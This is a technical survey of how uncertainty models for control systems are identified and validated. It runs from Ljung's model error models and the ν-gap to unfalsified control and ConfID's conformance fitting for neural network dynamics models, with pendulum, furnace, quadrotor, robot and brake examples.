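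Instead of a noise bound, these guarantees assume that the real system belongs to the chosen family of linear models and that everything else affecting the output is independent of the input. Even a small nonlinear effect of the input violates the second assumption, whereas set-membership identification can include it in the noise bound. The guarantee is also a probability over repeated experiments, so if an engineer proves a property for every model in a 95% region, the chance that the region missed the real system is still up to 5%.

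Computation also limits the method. Campi and Weyer suggest testing candidates on a grid, which is practical only for a few parameters. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters require 10,000 tests and ten require 10²⁰.

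## Why can a validated model still fail under a new controller?

A feasible set or confidence region describes how a system responded to the signals in an experiment. A new controller produces different signals. Ljung, in *Identification, Model Validation and Control* (1997), gave an example of what can go wrong, using the system

1/((s + 1)(0.05s + 1)).

In one example, a first-order model closely fitted data sampled every 5 milliseconds and passed validation tests. But the real loop was unstable under a high-gain controller designed from that model to follow signals of up to 10 Hz.

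A first-order model can represent only one of the system's two lags. Omitting the factor 1/(0.05s + 1) hardly matters for slow signals, since it shifts a sinusoid of 1 rad/s by only 3 degrees. At 10 Hz, however, the factor reduces the response to 30% and adds a phase shift of 72 degrees. The system's output at 10 Hz is only about 0.5% of its input, so even an error as large as the whole response adds little to the residual of the fit, but a high-gain controller amplifies that error.

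### What an input cannot refute

Ljung also pointed out that an engineer knows nothing about frequencies that the experiment did not excite. For example, data from a two-sinusoid input generally cannot refute a second-order linear model, whatever the system does at other frequencies. Once the start-up effects die away, each sinusoid provides two numbers, an amplification and a phase shift. A second-order model has four parameters, generally enough to match all four numbers.

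Gevers, in *Connecting identification and robust control*, worked through a smaller case. The real system is stable and has no noise:

next y = 1.6y − 0.68y′ + 0.0364u + 0.0437u′,

where y′ and u′ are the previous output and input. The model is next y = ay + bu. It has only two parameters, so a single sinusoid is enough to determine it. Gevers fitted the model to different inputs and each time chose the feedback gain k = a/b. In the model, this gain makes the next output independent of the present one. On the real system, the loop is stable for positive gains up to about 7.3.

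| Input | a | b | Gain k | Real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sinusoid, 63 samples per cycle | 0.80 | 0.22 | 3.7 | stable |
| Fast sinusoid, 6.3 samples per cycle | −2.86 | −0.33 | 8.7 | unstable |
| Slow sinusoid plus 0.2 × fast sinusoid | 0.83 | 0.19 | 4.5 | stable |

The model identified from the fast sinusoid closely matches the system's response at that frequency but is useless at others. Without any input, the model's output would change sign and nearly triple in magnitude at every step, while the real system's output would settle.

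The combined input produces a record that no first-order model can fit exactly, so it can reveal that the model is too simple. An experiment meant to refute a model must therefore excite the system at more frequencies than the model's parameters can fit, including the frequencies at which the new controller will act.

The input's power at each frequency matters too. For a model of high order n and a record of N samples, the random error in the estimated frequency response is roughly

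mean squared error = (n/N) × (noise power)/(input power).

If the total input power is limited, the engineer has to decide how to divide it among frequencies. Let W be the weight given to errors at each frequency. Ljung's solution is to make the input power at each frequency proportional to the square root of the product of W and the noise power. If two frequency bands have equal noise, but errors in the second matter nine times as much, the second band should get three quarters of the power. This makes the total weighted error 20% smaller than an equal split would.

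W is hard to choose because it depends on the real system. According to Ljung, it should typically emphasize frequencies where the controller has to increase the gain, and the engineer does not know these exactly before identifying the system.

### The set that the designer receives

The model builder delivers a set of models, and the control designer must find a controller that succeeds on every model in the set and also on the real system. A correct design may fail on the real system if the set is too small, and there may be no controller that works for every model if the set is too large. In the earlier example of the wrongly connected actuator, the designer made no mistake, but the builder had delivered a set that did not contain the real system.

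A model builder who uses statistics might deliver a 99% confidence region for the parameters. The 99% depends on the model having the right order, and often the only evidence for the order is that a test did not reject it.

Suppose the real system has one more term than the model, and its true coefficient equals one standard error of its estimate. A test at the usual 5% level will accept the simpler model about 83% of the time. When the test accepts it, the model's 99% region does not account for the missing term. If the new controller makes the signal in that term ten times larger, the omitted effect grows by the same factor.

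### Modelling the model's error

Ljung's proposal is to keep the simple model and give it a "sidekick", a *model error model*. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the residual of the nominal model.
2. Fit a more flexible model that predicts the residual from the input, for example a linear model of high order.
3. Compute the uncertainty of this second model.
4. Deliver the nominal model together with the error model and its uncertainty.

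If the uncertainty region of the error model includes zero error at every frequency, the data do not refute the nominal model. If the region excludes zero at some frequency, the engineer can still use the nominal model, because the error model describes how large the error is at each frequency.

For the pendulum whose model was 5% too short, the residual was 0.52 sin θ plus a disturbance. Suppose an engineer fits an error model to small swings and gets 0.52θ, with an uncertainty of ±0.1 in the coefficient. The controller whose motor carried most of the pendulum's weight had a margin of 0.33. Every coefficient from 0.42 to 0.62 exceeds this margin, so the engineer would reject the controller even though the nominal model predicts stability.

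Ljung also gave a bound on the model error that makes its assumptions visible. In words, it is

model error weighted by input power ≤ trace of the input in the residual + effect of correlation between input and disturbance + effect of the part of the impulse response that the test leaves out.

The first term on the right comes from the data. The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the disturbance is independent of the input, but otherwise it can be as large as the square of the largest disturbance. The third term requires a prior assumption about how quickly the impulse response decays. Because of the weighting on the left, the inequality does not limit the error at frequencies where the input has no power.

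In one of Ljung's simulations, the first model to pass this kind of test was ninth-order. After he filtered the data to keep only a band around the system's second resonance, a fourth-order model passed, but it is valid only in that band. Ljung stressed that filtering only lets a simpler model fit well over a smaller range and does not make a model more accurate overall.

The error model may also be nonlinear, such as a neural network trained on the residuals. Like any model fitted to data, it can be inaccurate outside the range of that data. The pendulum's linear error model, extended from small swings to 90 degrees, predicts an error of 0.82 instead of 0.52. Glad, Helmersson and colleagues (2005) note in *Controllers for Amplitude Limited Model Error Models* that error models are typically valid only for inputs up to a certain size, so they design controllers that stay within that limit.

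The uncertainty in step 3 is reliable only if the error model is flexible enough. One method, *stochastic embedding*, relaxes this requirement by treating the model error as random and estimating its typical size from the data. Gevers and colleagues point out that this method applies only to models that are linear in their parameters.

Reinelt, Garulli and Ljung (2002), in *Comparing different approaches to model error modeling in robust identification*, compared stochastic embedding, model error models and set-membership identification. Their test system contained a nonlinearity, so the linear nominal model was certain to be wrong. They expressed the uncertainty from all three methods as a range around the frequency response, a form that robust control can use. They also showed that set-membership identification can itself produce a model error model if the engineer assumes a noise bound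 and computes which error models are consistent with the residuals. Milanese and Novara similarly applied their envelopes for nonlinear systems to the residuals of a neural network.

*Model Error Modeling and Stochastic Embedding* combines two of these ideas. The model error can vary over time, and the engineer estimates its probability distribution from the data.

### Choosing the model for the controller

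A controller does not need an equally accurate model at every frequency. Let L again be the nominal loop, and let L₀ be the same controller followed by the real system. The two closed loops respond to commands by L/(1 + L) and L₀/(1 + L₀), and their difference is

(L₀ − L)/((1 + L₀)(1 + L)).

Under feedback, a large model error has little effect on the closed-loop response when the loop gain is high, but a small error has a large effect when the loop gain is close to −1. If L is 200 and L₀ is 100, the model is wrong by a factor of two, but the closed-loop responses are 0.995 and 0.990. If L is −0.8 and L₀ is −0.9, the responses are −4 and −9.

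In the early 1990s several groups used this to develop *identification for control*. They started from an inequality that Gevers credits to Schrama:

cost on the real system ≤ cost on the model + difference between the two closed loops.

The cost measures how poorly the controller performs. Ideally, the engineer would choose the model and the controller together to make the right-hand side small, but for simplified models this is intractable. The usual approach was to alternate between them:

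1. Record data while the present controller runs the real system.
2. Fit a simple model that makes the modelled closed loop resemble the real one.
3. Design a better controller for this model and install it.
4. Return to step 1.

Gevers reports that industry adopted such schemes quickly, partly because engineers could collect data during normal operation. The schemes also showed that a simple model can lead to a good controller if its errors lie at frequencies where they do little harm.

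However, the inequality requires the same controller in all three terms. Step 2 makes the two closed loops similar under the old controller, and step 3 then replaces that controller. In Gevers's numerical example of this problem, an input combining a slow and a fast sinusoid had led to a gain of 4.5 and a stable loop. Gevers then used the same signal as the command to this loop and refitted the first-order model.

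The feedback had changed the input to the system. The fast sinusoid was a fifth as large as the slow one in the command, but almost twice as large in the input. The new model therefore fitted the fast response better and the slow response worse. It led to a gain of 25.7, far above the limit of 7.3. Even without noise, a single round of improvement had made a stable loop unstable, with an oscillation that would grow by 34% per sample.

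Ljung objected to the iteration itself. If it converges, the model is the best one for the current controller, but generally not the one that leads to the best controller, unless the model equals the real system. He also asked why engineers should discard earlier experiments. Filtering old data can change which frequencies the fit emphasizes, so a new experiment is necessary only to reduce the effect of noise.

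### A distance between systems

To make the iteration safer, engineers limit how far the controller may change in one step. They need a measure of distance that reflects feedback, and in 1993 Glenn Vinnicombe introduced one called the *ν-gap*. At a single frequency, the distance between two responses G₁ and G₂ is

κ = |G₁ − G₂|/(√(1 + |G₁|²) · √(1 + |G₂|²)).

The ν-gap is the largest κ over all frequencies if the two systems meet a condition on their unstable poles and on how their frequency responses wind around the origin. Otherwise it is 1, its maximum. The ν-gap between constant gains of 1 and 2 is 0.32, but between 100 and 200 it is only 0.005, consistent with how feedback tolerates errors where the gain is high.

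A loop is on the edge of instability if the system's response G equals −1/C at some frequency, where C is the controller. The *stability margin* b of a stable loop is therefore the smallest κ between G and −1/C over all frequencies. Vinnicombe proved that a controller with margin b on one system stabilizes every system whose ν-gap from that system is less than b. Likewise, if a controller has margin b on the real system, every controller whose ν-gap from it is less than b also stabilizes the real system.

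In Gevers's example, the loop with a gain of 4.5 has a margin of about 0.045. The distance from 4.5 to the proposed gain of 25.7 is 0.18, which exceeds this margin, so an engineer who followed the rule would not have installed the new gain. The rule allows gains of up to 5.7. This is conservative, since the loop remains stable up to 7.3, but the engineer can raise the gain again in a later step.

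In practice, the engineer has to estimate the margin from data and multiply it by a safety factor. Gevers describes how to move only part of the way towards the best controller for the new model when it is too far from the current one. For common cost functions, each such step improves performance on the model. Limiting the step's length guarantees that the real loop stays stable, but not that its performance improves.

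### Two experiments, two validated sets

The ν-gap can also be used to judge whether a set of models is suitable for control design. Gevers and colleagues identify a model flexible enough to represent the whole system, then form the set from the models whose parameters lie in its confidence ellipsoid. They find this simpler than modelling the error of a nominal model separately. The *worst-case ν-gap* is the largest ν-gap between the nominal model and any model in the set, and it can be computed at each frequency by convex optimization. Any controller whose stability margin on the nominal model exceeds the worst-case ν-gap stabilizes every model in the set, so a smaller gap gives the designer more controllers to choose from.

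For systems with one input and one output, an exact test can determine whether a given controller stabilizes every model in the set. Although the parameters are real numbers, the test avoids the difficulties of the real structured singular value because the parameters form a single vector confined to an ellipsoid. The test evaluates a simple formula at each frequency, and the controller passes if the value never exceeds 1.

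Gevers and colleagues tried the method on simulations of a flexible transmission and a ferrosilicon furnace. For each system, they compared a set built from data recorded without feedback with one built from data recorded under feedback. They used 256 samples for the transmission and 300 daily samples for the furnace, where operators keep the silicon content near 76% by adjusting the amount of iron oxide.

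| | Set from data without feedback | Set from data under feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission: worst-case ν-gap | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Transmission: exact stability test | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Transmission: largest amplification of disturbances | 5.97 dB | 5.00 dB |
| Furnace: worst-case ν-gap | 0.0225 | 0.0156 |
| Furnace: exact stability test | 0.66 | 0.21 |

All four sets contained the true system. The transmission's controller had to keep its amplification of disturbances to at most 6 dB, roughly a factor of two. It met this limit easily on the set built from feedback data, but only barely on the other.

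The transmission comparison favours the feedback experiment. Gevers and colleagues chose test signals that made the output vary equally in both experiments, arguing that output variation is what usually matters in industry. The variance of the input was 0.65 with feedback and 0.1 without it. The comparison would be different where the actuator is the limiting factor.

For the furnace, both experiments had the same input variance, but the one with feedback gave the better set. Without feedback, the 95% region for the effect of iron oxide ran from −0.0167 to +0.0021 percentage points of silicon per kilogram, while the true value was −0.0032. So after most of a year of data, the set still included furnaces in which adding iron oxide raises the silicon content. The controller reacts weakly enough to remain stable even on these furnaces, but it would amplify slow disturbances instead of reducing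 them, so it failed the performance test on this set. With feedback, the region ran from −0.0128 to −0.0006, and the controller passed.

The furnace also shows that the ν-gap test depends on the choice of units. The controller's stability margin on the nominal model was 0.0169, smaller than the worst-case ν-gap of 0.0225 without feedback, so this test could not establish that the controller stabilizes the set, although the exact test showed that it does. The margin is small largely because of the units. In the nominal loop, the controller responds to a lasting disturbance of one percentage point with about 59 kilograms, and 1/59 is about 0.017. Measuring the iron oxide in units of 100 kilograms would change both the margin and the ν-gap, so engineers need to scale the signals sensibly before using either number.

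In both examples, the identified models had the same structure as the simulated system. With a real furnace, that structure would be an assumption, and the 95% figure would depend on it.

*Validation of model sets on the basis of closed-loop feedback system generated data* (Dullerud and Smith, 1999) applied the tests for uncertainty models with worst-case bounds to feedback systems as well. Passing such a test shows only that the model set is consistent with the signals that occurred under the old controller.

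### Testing controllers without a model

In 1997 Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao proposed testing controllers directly against data. Their method, *unfalsified control*, needs no model of the system and can reject a controller that has never run the system.

Suppose a candidate controller applies u = k(r − x), where r is the command and x the measured state. The engineer has a record of u and x from some other controller or from a test by hand. If the command had been

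r = x + u/k

at every step, the candidate would have applied exactly the recorded inputs, and the system would have responded exactly as it did. The record is therefore also a valid experiment with the candidate, although with an unusual command. If the performance in this experiment violates the specification, the engineer can discard the candidate.

In the earlier example of the wrongly connected actuator, the next state is x − 0.5u. The recorded data start at x = 0 and contain three inputs of 1, applied at the states 0, −0.5 and −1. The specification requires that the sum of the squared errors r − x never exceed the sum of the squared commands.

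| Gain k | Commands that fit the record | Squared errors | Squared commands | Result | Real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.25 | rejected | unstable |
| −1 | −1, −1.5, −2 | 3 | 7.25 | not rejected | stable |
| −5 | −0.2, −0.7, −1.2 | 0.12 | 1.97 | not rejected | unstable |

The method correctly rejects the gain k = 1, which pushes in the wrong direction. An engineer using the nominal model "next x = x + u" would have considered that gain ideal.

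But k = −5 also passes, with a much better score than the stable controller, even though under this gain any deviation changes sign and grows by half at each step. Like a model that fits two sinusoids, this controller passes because the test does not excite the behaviour that makes it fail. The record contains only a constant input, so it provides no evidence about rapid alternation.

If the engineer installs k = −5 and gives a constant command of 1, the state jumps from 0 to 2.5. The squared errors add up to 3.25 and the squared commands to 2, so the new data rule out the controller at the second step. Later versions of the method use performance criteria that every unstable loop eventually violates. A supervisor can then switch controllers until it finds one that works, provided the list of candidates contains one. Until then, the real system runs under controllers that may destabilize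 it, and the method sets no advance limit on how far the state can move.

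## How are uncertainty sets fitted to neural network models today?

Set-membership identification requires a noise bound in advance, which engineers rarely know for a real machine. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, cite earlier work on real robot arms in which the feasible set was frequently empty, so the engineers had to raise the noise bounds by hand. In Liu et al.'s method, the engineer fixes a nominal model, and the computer searches for the smallest disturbance bounds with which that model can account for all the measurements. These bounds describe quantities that may change at every step, whereas a feasible set narrows down parameters that each have one true value.

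The original method was for linear models. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has since extended it to nonlinear ones, including neural networks.

### Three degrees of agreement with the real system

A *test case* is a planned run, with a nominal initial state and a planned sequence of inputs. A *trace* is the sequence of outputs or states that results. Because of noise and disturbances, the same test case can produce different traces. Lützow and colleagues distinguish three relations between a model and the real system, here from weakest to strongest:

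- *Reachset conformance*: in every test case and at every time step, the model's reachable set contains every output the system can produce at that step.
- *Trace conformance*: the model can produce every complete output trace that the system can produce.
- *Simulation conformance*: the model can reproduce the states together with the outputs, with the same disturbances accounting for both.

Reachset conformance lets an engineer transfer safety properties such as "the distance between the cars never falls below two metres". Trace conformance also covers properties that link different times, such as "the angle returns below 5 degrees within a second of every overshoot". Simulation conformance adds properties of the states, but the engineer has to measure every state to establish it.

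A pendulum illustrates the difference between the first two. It hangs at rest with the motor off, and the only disturbance is a jolt during the first step that shifts the angle by a or −a. In the discrete-time model that Lützow and colleagues use, the velocity is still zero after the jolt, so the angle is the same at steps 1 and 2. The reachable set at both steps is {−a, a}, but the model has only two traces, (a, a) and (−a, −a).

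Suppose the real pendulum produces the trace (a, −a). Both outputs are in the model's reachable sets, so the trace satisfies reachset conformance, even though the model cannot produce that trace. An engineer could still correctly conclude that the angle never exceeds a. But the model also implies that the pendulum is on the same side at both steps, which is false for the real pendulum.

For recorded data, trace conformance requires some allowed disturbance to reproduce the whole record, which is the criterion Smith and Doyle used in their invalidation test. Reachset conformance is weaker because a different disturbance may account for each time step.

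### Finding the smallest bounds

Lützow and colleagues fit all three kinds of model with one method, ConfID, which they published in November 2026. The engineer supplies the nominal model and a list of quantities that may deviate from their planned values. For the pendulum these are the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, a disturbance of the angle and the sensor noise. Each has an unknown half-width, which is the largest deviation the model will allow. More generally, the allowed deviations form a zonotope whose directions the engineer chooses and whose lengths are unknown. The method has four steps:

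1. Simulate the nominal model for every test case with all deviations set to zero.
2. Linearize the model along each simulated run, to find how a small deviation at one step changes the later outputs.
3. Require that, for every measured trace, some deviations within the half-widths reproduce the difference between the measurement and the simulation.
4. Among all half-widths that meet this requirement, choose those that give the smallest reachable output sets, added up over time steps and a sample of test cases.

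The requirement in step 3 and the size in step 4 are both linear in the half-widths, so a linear program can find them. The three relations differ only in step 3. Reachset conformance allows each time step to have its own deviations. Trace conformance requires one sequence of deviations to account for the whole trace. Simulation conformance starts each step from the measured state.

For example, a quantity starts at 0 and drifts by up to A per step, and a sensor measures it with an error of up to B. The nominal model predicts no drift. The measurements are 0.3 after one step and −0.6 after two. The reachable outputs extend to A + B after the first step and 2A + B after the second, so the program minimizes their sum, 3A + 2B.

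| Relation | Drift A | Sensor error B | Reachable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 0.3 | 0 | ±0.3, then ±0.6 |
| Trace conformance | 0.1 | 0.4 | ±0.5, then ±0.6 |

With the first pair of bounds, the model cannot get from 0.3 to −0.6, because one step changes the quantity by at most 0.3. Trace conformance therefore requires a large sensor error. Many other pairs of bounds would also fit the two measurements. As on Kosut's trade-off curve, the data do not determine how much of the residual is drift and how much is sensor error, so the criterion of small reachable sets determines the split.

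The linear program has a solution for any data, as long as the listed deviations can move the measured quantities in every direction. The half-widths grow until everything fits. This avoids the empty feasible sets that Liu and colleagues mention, but it also means the fit hardly ever refutes the nominal model. In the earlier example of the wrongly connected actuator, a program with an additive disturbance as its only deviation would return a bound of 1.5, which gives the same uncertainty model that led to a false proof.

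### From linear to nonlinear models

The linear method of Liu and colleagues uses one set of residuals for all test cases. It subtracts the nominal prediction from each measurement, and by the superposition principle, the possible range of the residual does not depend on the input. For a pendulum, the range does depend on the input, because the same disturbance has different effects in different runs. Near the vertical, gravity pulls a small deviation back with 9.81 rad/s² per radian, but at 90 degrees it does not pull it back at all. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) therefore linearizes the model separately along each run.

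After a fit that uses linearization, the measurements lie in the reachable sets of the linearized model, but not necessarily in those of the nonlinear one. ConfID bounds the linearization error using second derivatives and adds a disturbance large enough to cancel it, so the nonlinear model can reproduce everything that the linearized one can. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this made the sets 7% to 30% larger, depending on the size of the disturbances. Without the extra disturbance, the share of test cases that simulation-conformant models reproduced fell from about 90% to 70% as the disturbances grew.

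The method needs a nominal model that is twice continuously differentiable, such as a network with tanh activations. Networks with the popular ReLU activation do not qualify, because ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

Lützow and Althoff add a condition on the later verification. If the engineer fitted the uncertainty sets using outer approximations of the reachable sets, a measurement may lie inside the approximation but outside the exact reachable set. The verification must then use the same algorithm or a more conservative one, since a more precise algorithm could leave that measurement outside.

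### How often a new run will fit

Lützow and Althoff note that a finite number of samples can be used to check conformance but not to prove it in general. ConfID comes with a probability instead. The *coverage* is the probability that the fitted model can account for a new test case. With d half-widths and n recorded test cases,

expected coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1).

This result comes from scenario theory, which studies optimization problems with randomly drawn constraints. The proof starts by fitting the model to n + 1 test cases, including the new one. If the fit is a linear program with d unknowns, at most d of the test cases determine its solution. Removing any other test case leaves the solution unchanged, so the model fitted without it already covers it. If all the test cases come independently from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance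 that it helps determine the solution is at most d/(n + 1).

For the pendulum, d is 5, so 500 traces give an expected coverage of at least 99%. That figure is an average over all the datasets the engineer might have recorded, and a particular dataset may be unlucky. A second bound covers this case. The coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of

1 − Σ (n choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to d − 1.

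With 500 traces, the pendulum's coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising this lower bound to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces.

Neither bound depends on the number of states, the shape of the noise distribution or how steep the dynamics are, so a few hundred traces are enough, whereas the Lipschitz envelopes would need billions of measurements for a system with twelve states. But 95% coverage is low for a safety argument. Each pendulum test case lasts about half a second, so a minute is about 120 successive runs. If these were independent and each had exactly 95% coverage, the model would have a 0.2% chance of accounting for the whole minute.

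Lützow and colleagues checked the bounds by fitting the pendulum model 2,400 times, each time to between 50 and 200 test cases. In 5 of these fits, the coverage fell below the level guaranteed with 99% confidence, while the theory allows about 24 such failures. The bounds were conservative for reachset and trace conformance because, on average, two or three test cases determined the solution instead of five.

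### A pendulum, a quadrotor and an industrial robot

In these experiments the real pendulum was 5% longer than the model. The simulated quadrotor was 5% heavier than its model and had a 5% larger moment of inertia. Lützow and colleagues fitted each model to 200 test cases, tried it on 100 new ones, and repeated this 50 times. For the quadrotor, the average results were:

| Relation used for the fit | New output traces reproduced | New states and outputs reproduced | Relative size of the sets |
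|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trace conformance | 97% | 0% | 1.01 |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 98% | 1.67 |

The pendulum gave similar percentages. The models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new traces, though they met the weaker requirement of reachset conformance itself. A likely reason is that the program set the sensor error to zero, as it did in the small example above, because drift alone gave smaller sets.

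For the quadrotor, the set fitted for trace conformance was only 1% larger than the one fitted for reachset conformance. Trace conformance is also quicker to compute because it has fewer unknowns: it needs a single sequence of deviations, while reachset conformance needs a separate sequence for every time step. With 100 pendulum test cases of 50 steps each, the program for trace conformance took 1.4 seconds and the one for reachset conformance took 15 seconds. For these two systems, an engineer would have had little reason to choose reachset conformance, the weaker relation.

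Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with two alternatives. The first fits the half-widths to most of the data, then rescales them all by a single factor calibrated on the rest. The second puts a box around the prediction errors and rescales it in the same way. For the quadrotor, the calibration set contained only 12 test cases, so the result depended heavily on which cases it contained. ConfID reached at least 90% coverage in all 50 repetitions. The first alternative fell short in up to 12 repetitions and the second in up to 16, even though its boxes were larger.

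The third system was a six-joint KUKA industrial robot with measured data. Treating every possible deviation separately would have required at least 24 half-widths and given a weak guarantee. Lützow and colleagues therefore combined some deviations and left others out, reducing the number of half-widths to 7 for reachset and trace conformance and 13 for simulation conformance. Coverage was within about one percentage point of the promised averages of 97% and 94%.

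On the robot, the bound on the linearization error grew without limit over several steps for the models fitted for simulation conformance, so Lützow and colleagues could report multi-step coverage only for the linearized model. The cause was the robot's friction model, which contains the term tanh(20v), where v is the speed of a joint. This term is nearly a step at zero speed, and its second derivative reaches about 300. A tanh network with large weights contains similar terms and could cause the same problem.

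### A neural network model of a brake

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied conformant identification to a car brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit receives a reference pressure and builds pressure in the caliper, which presses the pads against the disc. They recorded eight 1.5-second test cases with the same reference pressure but different temperatures and surface conditions. In one case the surface was wet during braking, and in another it had corroded for several days beforehand.

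The first model was based on physics and had six places where deviations could enter. The linear program set three of the six half-widths to zero. The others were 1.30 for the gain of the pressure dynamics, 0.63 for the pressure reading and 0.27 for the torque reading. The fit used six of the eight test cases, and the reachable sets also contained the other two.

Then they treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a network with 16 hidden tanh neurons to predict the next pressure from the last ten pressures and reference pressures. Deviations could enter at the bias of each hidden neuron, at the output bias and at the pressure reading, so there were 18 half-widths to fit. The program set all of them to zero except those for one hidden neuron (1.74) and the pressure reading (0.34). With these two, the reachable sets contained all the pressure measurements.

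The sets were wider than those of the physics-based model, which Lützow, Urbano and colleagues attribute to the network's approximation error. They show the difference in a plot but give no ratio. A ratio can't be calculated from the half-widths either, because the 1.74 acts inside a neuron, before the tanh and the output weight. The width of the sets may also depend on where the deviations enter the model. In the physics-based model, the uncertain gain multiplies the difference between the reference and actual pressures, so it adds no new uncertainty once the pressure has settled. An uncertain bias in the network keeps adding uncertainty as long as its neuron is not saturated.

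The eight test cases are too few for a useful guarantee. With 18 half-widths, the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 18/9 = −1 on the expected coverage, which is uninformative because coverage cannot be negative. Guaranteeing an expected coverage of 95% would take 359 test cases. Each test case on this bench included 20 preparatory braking applications, so the series would involve more than 7,500 braking applications, and by the end the pads might be too worn to behave as they did in the first tests. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need considerably more test cases and varied inputs.

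Another problem is that the same eight recordings were used to train the network and to fit its half-widths. The formula's parameter count includes the half-widths but not the network's 353 weights and biases, so the formula applies only if the network is trained on separate data. Otherwise, the residuals used to fit the half-widths are likely to be smaller than those in future runs.

In another experiment, the engineers changed the design by doubling the proportional gain of the pressure controller, and recorded a ninth test case. The pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it left the reachable sets of the physics-based model. An update that kept 99% of the old bounds and added the new recording raised the half-width of the gain from 1.30 to 1.71 and that of the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73.

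The study's main theoretical result is that connecting reachset-conformant models of a system's parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop with a delay gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole system. This holds because each model's set of reachable outputs contains the real output, so the next model receives a set of inputs that contains the real input. In the statistical version, the probability that any part fails is at most the sum of the parts' individual failure probabilities, so the bound stays valid if d counts the half-widths of all the parts.

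However, this version requires the test cases for each part to be statistically interchangeable with those that occur inside the complete system. A part tested on its own with arbitrary inputs generally fails this condition, because in a feedback loop the other parts determine its inputs.

### The same distribution instead of the worst case

All these guarantees apply only to future test cases from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The pendulum experiments started at angles of up to 0.3 radians, so the coverage bound does not apply at 90 degrees, where the wrong length causes an error more than three times as large. If the engineer chooses the test cases deliberately, for instance to excite the system well, the bound holds for future test cases chosen the same way, not for normal operation.

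A guarantee from set-membership identification, by contrast, holds in every run that satisfies its prior assumptions. The scenario bound needs no noise bound or slope limit, but it can fail in some runs, and it does not limit how badly. The failures can also be concentrated in the situations that matter most. If one braking manoeuvre in 50 takes place on a wet road, a model with 98% coverage may be wrong about all of those manoeuvres.

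The two kinds of guarantee also differ in how their failures can be detected. A violated noise bound can eventually empty the feasible set, but a change in the distribution does not affect the fitted half-widths, so the engineer notices it only by comparing new measurements with the reachable sets, as in the ninth brake test.

### Verifying the network itself

Much other research concerns reachable sets of the network alone. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that handles neural ODEs, discrete-time networks and neural network controllers. It represents a reachable set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remainder. For the neural parts it uses CROWN, which encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. Taylor models and CROWN's bounds fit into the same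 format, so the tool keeps track of how the states depend on each other.

For a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 states in total, the tool computed reachable sets over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range that 100,000 simulated runs covered. Shen and Chou also penalize large reachable sets during training, which produces networks that are easier to verify and only slightly less accurate. They used the method to plan the movements of a robot arm about ten times a second as it pushed a T-shaped object.

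Shen and Chou state that their guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics". They represent uncertainty, including uncertainty from modelling error, as a box around the estimated state at the start of each plan. But model error acts at every step, so the initial box may not cover the error that builds up later, as the pendulum with the wrong length showed. Frequent replanning limits how long the error can build up but does not bound its size. They suggest adding calibrated error bounds to the reachable sets, for example from conformal prediction, a statistical method related to the scenario approach. Their experiments do not include this step, and they describe the robot arm test as qualitative.

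DiffReach computes the network's reachable sets, whereas ConfID fits the deviations that account for the difference between a model and recorded behaviour. Smaller reachable sets are therefore not evidence of a smaller model error.

Even a proof about the network depends on the software that computes it. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes a method for checking Taylor-model results for polynomial differential equations with a separate formal proof, and the method uncovered soundness bugs in two existing implementations. Exact answers are also hard to compute. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, for a class of discretized neural ODEs with only five states, deciding whether a trajectory enters a given region within a given number of steps is NP-complete, and that the question is undecidable without a time limit. Tools such as DiffReach avoid this difficulty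 by computing outer approximations, which can fail to settle whether the trajectory enters the region.

### Which older tools need linearity

Several of the older methods rely on properties that a neural network model does not have. ConfID replaces them as follows:

| Older tool | Where it uses linearity | Replacement in ConfID |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Doyle's test at each frequency | An input at one frequency affects the output only at that frequency | Comparison of complete traces in time |
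| Carathéodory's interpolation theorem | Delayed copies of a record, and sums of them, are also valid records | A search for deviations that reproduce each trace |
| Superposition | The spread around the prediction is the same for every input | A separate linearization for each run, with a bound on its error |
| Strips and polytopes | The output is linear in the unknown parameters | Fixed parameters and a program that is linear in the half-widths |

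The pendulum shows how a frequency-domain test can misclassify model error as disturbance. Suppose a sinusoidal torque makes the pendulum swing by 1 radian in each direction. Because sin θ is not proportional to θ, gravity also produces an acceleration of about 0.4 rad/s² at three times the frequency of the swing. The input contains nothing at that frequency, so the test counts this part of the residual entirely as disturbance, even though it would vanish if the motor stopped.

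ConfID's replacement for the interpolation theorem is also less general, because it considers only the deviations the engineer lists. The theorem covers every linear, time-invariant model error within a gain limit, and the engineer does not have to say where the error arises. ConfID also lets the listed deviations change freely from step to step, so it treats a constant error, such as a wrong length, as one that can vary over time. This makes the model more conservative.

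The older energy condition that Poolla and colleagues derived for time-varying model errors still works when the nominal model is a neural network, because the test uses only the model's residuals. The condition is equally exact if the model error may be nonlinear, because their proof that it is necessary uses only causality and the gain limit. But the model error still has to act on the recorded input and add to the output, which excludes errors inside the dynamics, such as a wrong pendulum length.
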